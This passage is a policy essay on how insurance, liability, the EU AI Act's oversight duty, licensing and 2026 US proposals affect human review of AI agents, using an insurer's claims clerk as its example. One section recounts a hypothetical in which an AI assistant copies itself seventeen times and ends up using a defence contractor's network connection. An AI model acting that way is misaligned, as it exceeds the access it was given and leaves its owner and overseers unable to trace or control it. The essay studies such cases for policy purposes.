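Companies can insure themselves against lawsuits, which can strengthen liability or cancel it. Suppose the insurer must pay for all of the outside harm and buys cover from an underwriter. The underwriter expects to pay $7 a claim if no clerk checks the AI's work and $2.80 if one does. If its prices reflect the difference, keeping the clerk saves the insurer $4.20 a claim, just as it would without cover.

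But if the underwriter charges everyone $5, employing the clerk doesn't lower the insurer's premium. So insurance encourages oversight only if the underwriter can tell good oversight from bad, perhaps by planting errors and counting how many the clerk catches. An underwriter that covers thousands of claims departments has the data to do this. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the best argument for compulsory insurance against them is that it would leave some money for the victims if the company went bankrupt.

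### Finding out whose agent did it

A court can't make anyone pay until it knows who was responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's AI and a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

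Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI. It could hold property, and victims could sue it. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the owners. The owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The company could also lose money that its agents need for their goals.

This would make liability easier to enforce, but it would also give AI agents a legal form designed for running a business without people. Arbel and colleagues accept this because they think penalties for humans can't fully control agents that nobody watches closely. The insurer's case is much simpler because its name is on the payment, so a policyholder who discovers a mistake knows whom to sue.

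### Europe's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses human oversight more directly than liability does, by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to delaying the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

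The Act requires less of the organisations that use these systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, users must assign competent people with enough authority, monitor the system according to its instructions and suspend it if a serious risk appears. But the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the oversight measures the developer designed. For example, a company could buy software with an excellent review screen but give its staff too little time to use it.

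Article 14 therefore changes the developer's payoff more than the user's. A developer that sells only a pay-and-log version of a high-risk system could lose access to the European market. Buyers will then have an option with more oversight and can't blame the supplier if they don't use it. But the option still costs them money, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

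They also doubt that the required controls suit agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. With a bank transfer, there may be no foreseen trigger and no such state. This is a good objection to relying on stop buttons, but a simple limit on what the agent may do would handle many of these cases.

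The Act's coverage is another problem. Its high-risk list includes some insurance decisions, mainly risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a system that settles claims for water damage probably isn't on it. The list also includes public benefits, but a scheme like Robodebt might still fall outside the Act, which defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output. Robodebt's software just averaged people's incomes.

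A better duty would specify a result and let each company decide how to achieve it. Regulators could, for example, require that reviewers catch 60% of planted errors. If all insurers had to meet the standard, none could undercut the others by dropping review. Customers would pay up to $2.20 more per claim and avoid $4.20 of harm.

### Licences and government contracts

Aguirre would require licences for the riskier tiers, so developers could earn no income from those products without official approval. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would instead license the organisations that assess developers. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire these assessors for continuous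 checks. The commerce secretary could also restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.

Neither kind of licence would necessarily affect the clerk. An assessor might find the insurer's model unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, and the insurer could then immediately connect it to the payment software.

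Governments can influence oversight more directly when they buy AI. A welfare office could refuse any system that sends a debt notice before an official has examined the case, and it could budget for the official's time. A supplier that offered only full automation would lose the contract, while one that built a version with review could also sell it cheaply to other customers. But governments can also use their buying power to weaken oversight, as the Pentagon did when it made "any lawful use" a standard condition for its suppliers.

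### The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario

Laws are easier to pass if people can picture a good future under them. In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, published a scenario in which developers build powerful AI with limited agency. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. It explores whether people could get many of the expected benefits of AGI from systems that assist them. The scenario includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens, to preserve people's income if AI does more of the work.

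According to the scenario, nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. This surprised a reader who had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which banning agents received only one of 39 votes. Someone from the project replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that kept the option of building AGI later. The two results are compatible, because the survey was tiny and its question implied a permanent ban. They suggest that even people who worry about AI support a delay more readily than a prohibition.

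An interim limit needs less cooperation than a permanent one, since a few leading developers would only have to hold back for a while. But the pressure on them to abandon the limit would grow. In RAND's model, which gives an upper bound, economies with agents grow almost three times as fast as those with tools alone, so each year of waiting would look more expensive than the last.

Aguirre thinks waiting is still the better choice, because people can build AGI later if it proves safe but can't undo a disaster. He admits that slower medical progress would do real harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

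A second objection is that "powerful but controllable" describes what people want from AI without telling a developer how to build it or a regulator how to recognise it. Aguirre's definitions go further, but in his chapter he answers the question of whether people could manage powerful tools with "a clear...maybe".

### Ways around the rules

Aguirre notes that a company can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology by moving elsewhere, so he wants an agreement between at least the United States and China. An insurer can't move so easily, because its customers stay where they are. The EU also applies its AI Act to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in Europe, though Aguirre considers enforcement against American firms weak.

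Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to control developers. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months, so a limit that covered only closed models would soon stop working. Aguirre would give open models no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. These rules could keep a dangerous model from being released, but regulators cannot recall copies that people already have.

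Users can also turn a permitted tool into a forbidden agent. An insurer, for example, could let it pay claims without human review. A regulator who inspects only the product will miss this, but the insurer's records can show whether a clerk opened the file before the payment was made. The law can treat the insurer the same way whether it uses a licensed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or its own.

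For ordinary human oversight, it therefore seems better to regulate the organisations that use AI than those that develop it. But thousands of organisations use AI, and checking their work takes many inspectors. Aguirre's approach is easier to enforce because a government can watch a handful of chip makers and AI developers fairly closely, but it mainly helps to stop developers from building dangerous models.

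States are likely to exempt their armed forces from either kind of rule, as the EU's AI Act already does. Aguirre observes that others have seldom stopped major powers from developing a technology they strongly wanted, although major powers have sometimes chosen not to. The pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest in war, so the exemption covers the field where a binding rule would matter most.

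### The 2026 attempts to slow the race

In July 2026, AI company employees addressed the competition between developers in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The government could already interrupt a release. According to Fortune, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These interventions restricted who could use the models but didn't limit what the models could do without human approval.

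Amodei's September plan would first put outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinate the pace of development among democracies, and finally coordinate it with China. Leading companies signed an accord with Trump later that month. The accord relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

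On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block an unsafe one.
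3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period is the only one of the five that directly limits autonomy. It is meant to stop AI from building better AI faster than people can study the results. But it applies only to work inside AI companies, so an insurer could use the new model to pay claims on the day it is released.

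Other proposals from 2026 would also affect capability or emergencies more than everyday decisions:

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits of large developers and allow emergency restrictions | Little; it mainly delays or blocks dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Helps people stop a system, but lets it act until they do |
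| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents | Could improve oversight where organisations use agents |
| Superintelligence ban, planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Limits capability; weaker AI could still act alone |

Amodei's rivals supported the general direction of his proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits on the same day. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the column, adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.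 Supporting these broad aims doesn't commit a company to Amodei's waiting period.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed cost of compliance while small ones couldn't. A compliance cost of $20 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million.

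Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act's continuous checks start at $5 billion of revenue. Anthropic's June proposal, described by Quartz (2026), would cover companies that used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. Most start-ups would fall well below these thresholds.

Sacks is more convincing about delay. In August he compared a proposed federal testing body to a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices known for their queues (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). If only three organisations can assess models and each review takes nine months, a young company may run out of money before its review is finished. The FRONTIER Act would have government auditors check every year whether there are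 enough assessors, but that check would not itself add any.

The companies' own writing also shows signs of self-interest. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would measure it. Overriding state laws would relieve OpenAI of some rules immediately, while the protections would depend on institutions that don't exist yet.

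Sacks also told the leading companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. Anthropic has partly done so. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it bars new models that advance the frontier from helping with research on future ones for 14 days, except for safety work. The same source reports Amodei's remark that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

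As Sacks says, a leading company can tolerate a short delay, but it could lose its lead during a long one. That is a reason for a rule that applies to all companies, even if those asking for it would also profit from it.

Congress will find it hard to pass such a rule over Trump's opposition. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as kill switches and mandatory incident reports, might attract that many. These would make accidents easier to stop and study, but a company could comply with both and still have nobody checking its agents' routine work.

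### Where tools can win, and where they already do

Tools compete best when the human step takes little time compared with what comes next. A biologist may spend an hour examining AlphaFold's prediction and several weeks testing it in a laboratory. An agent that skipped the examination would hardly speed up the research, and might waste weeks of testing. Aguirre cites scientific prediction, speech recognition and image recognition as fields where narrow systems already perform extremely well. Some of these systems run without supervision, but they usually produce information for a person or another program to use.

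Tools also hold much of the consumer market. Search is among the most common uses of chatbots, and it often leaves nothing for an agent to take over. Someone who asks whether a rash is serious, for example, wants an answer. An agent can help when the person wants something done, such as booking an appointment, and companies are adding those services to the same chatbots.

Official decisions are a third area where tool-like AI can compete. In Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot, an official still makes the decision. Importers can wait a few more minutes, no rival authority can take over the work, and the government is responsible if a dangerous shipment gets through. Those conditions could last for years, provided officials have enough time to disagree with the software.

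Insurance claims could become another such market if the law made the insurer pay for more than half of the harm to others, including harm that the victims don't notice, and if its clerks caught most errors. A rule that applied to every insurer could achieve the same result without relying on lawsuits. In either case, the insurer might review only the riskiest tenth of claims, which would protect policyholders better than a signature on every claim.

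Tool-like AI can lose its market quickly. Programmers went from Copilot's suggestions to agents in about four years, probably in part because they could easily undo many of the agents' mistakes.
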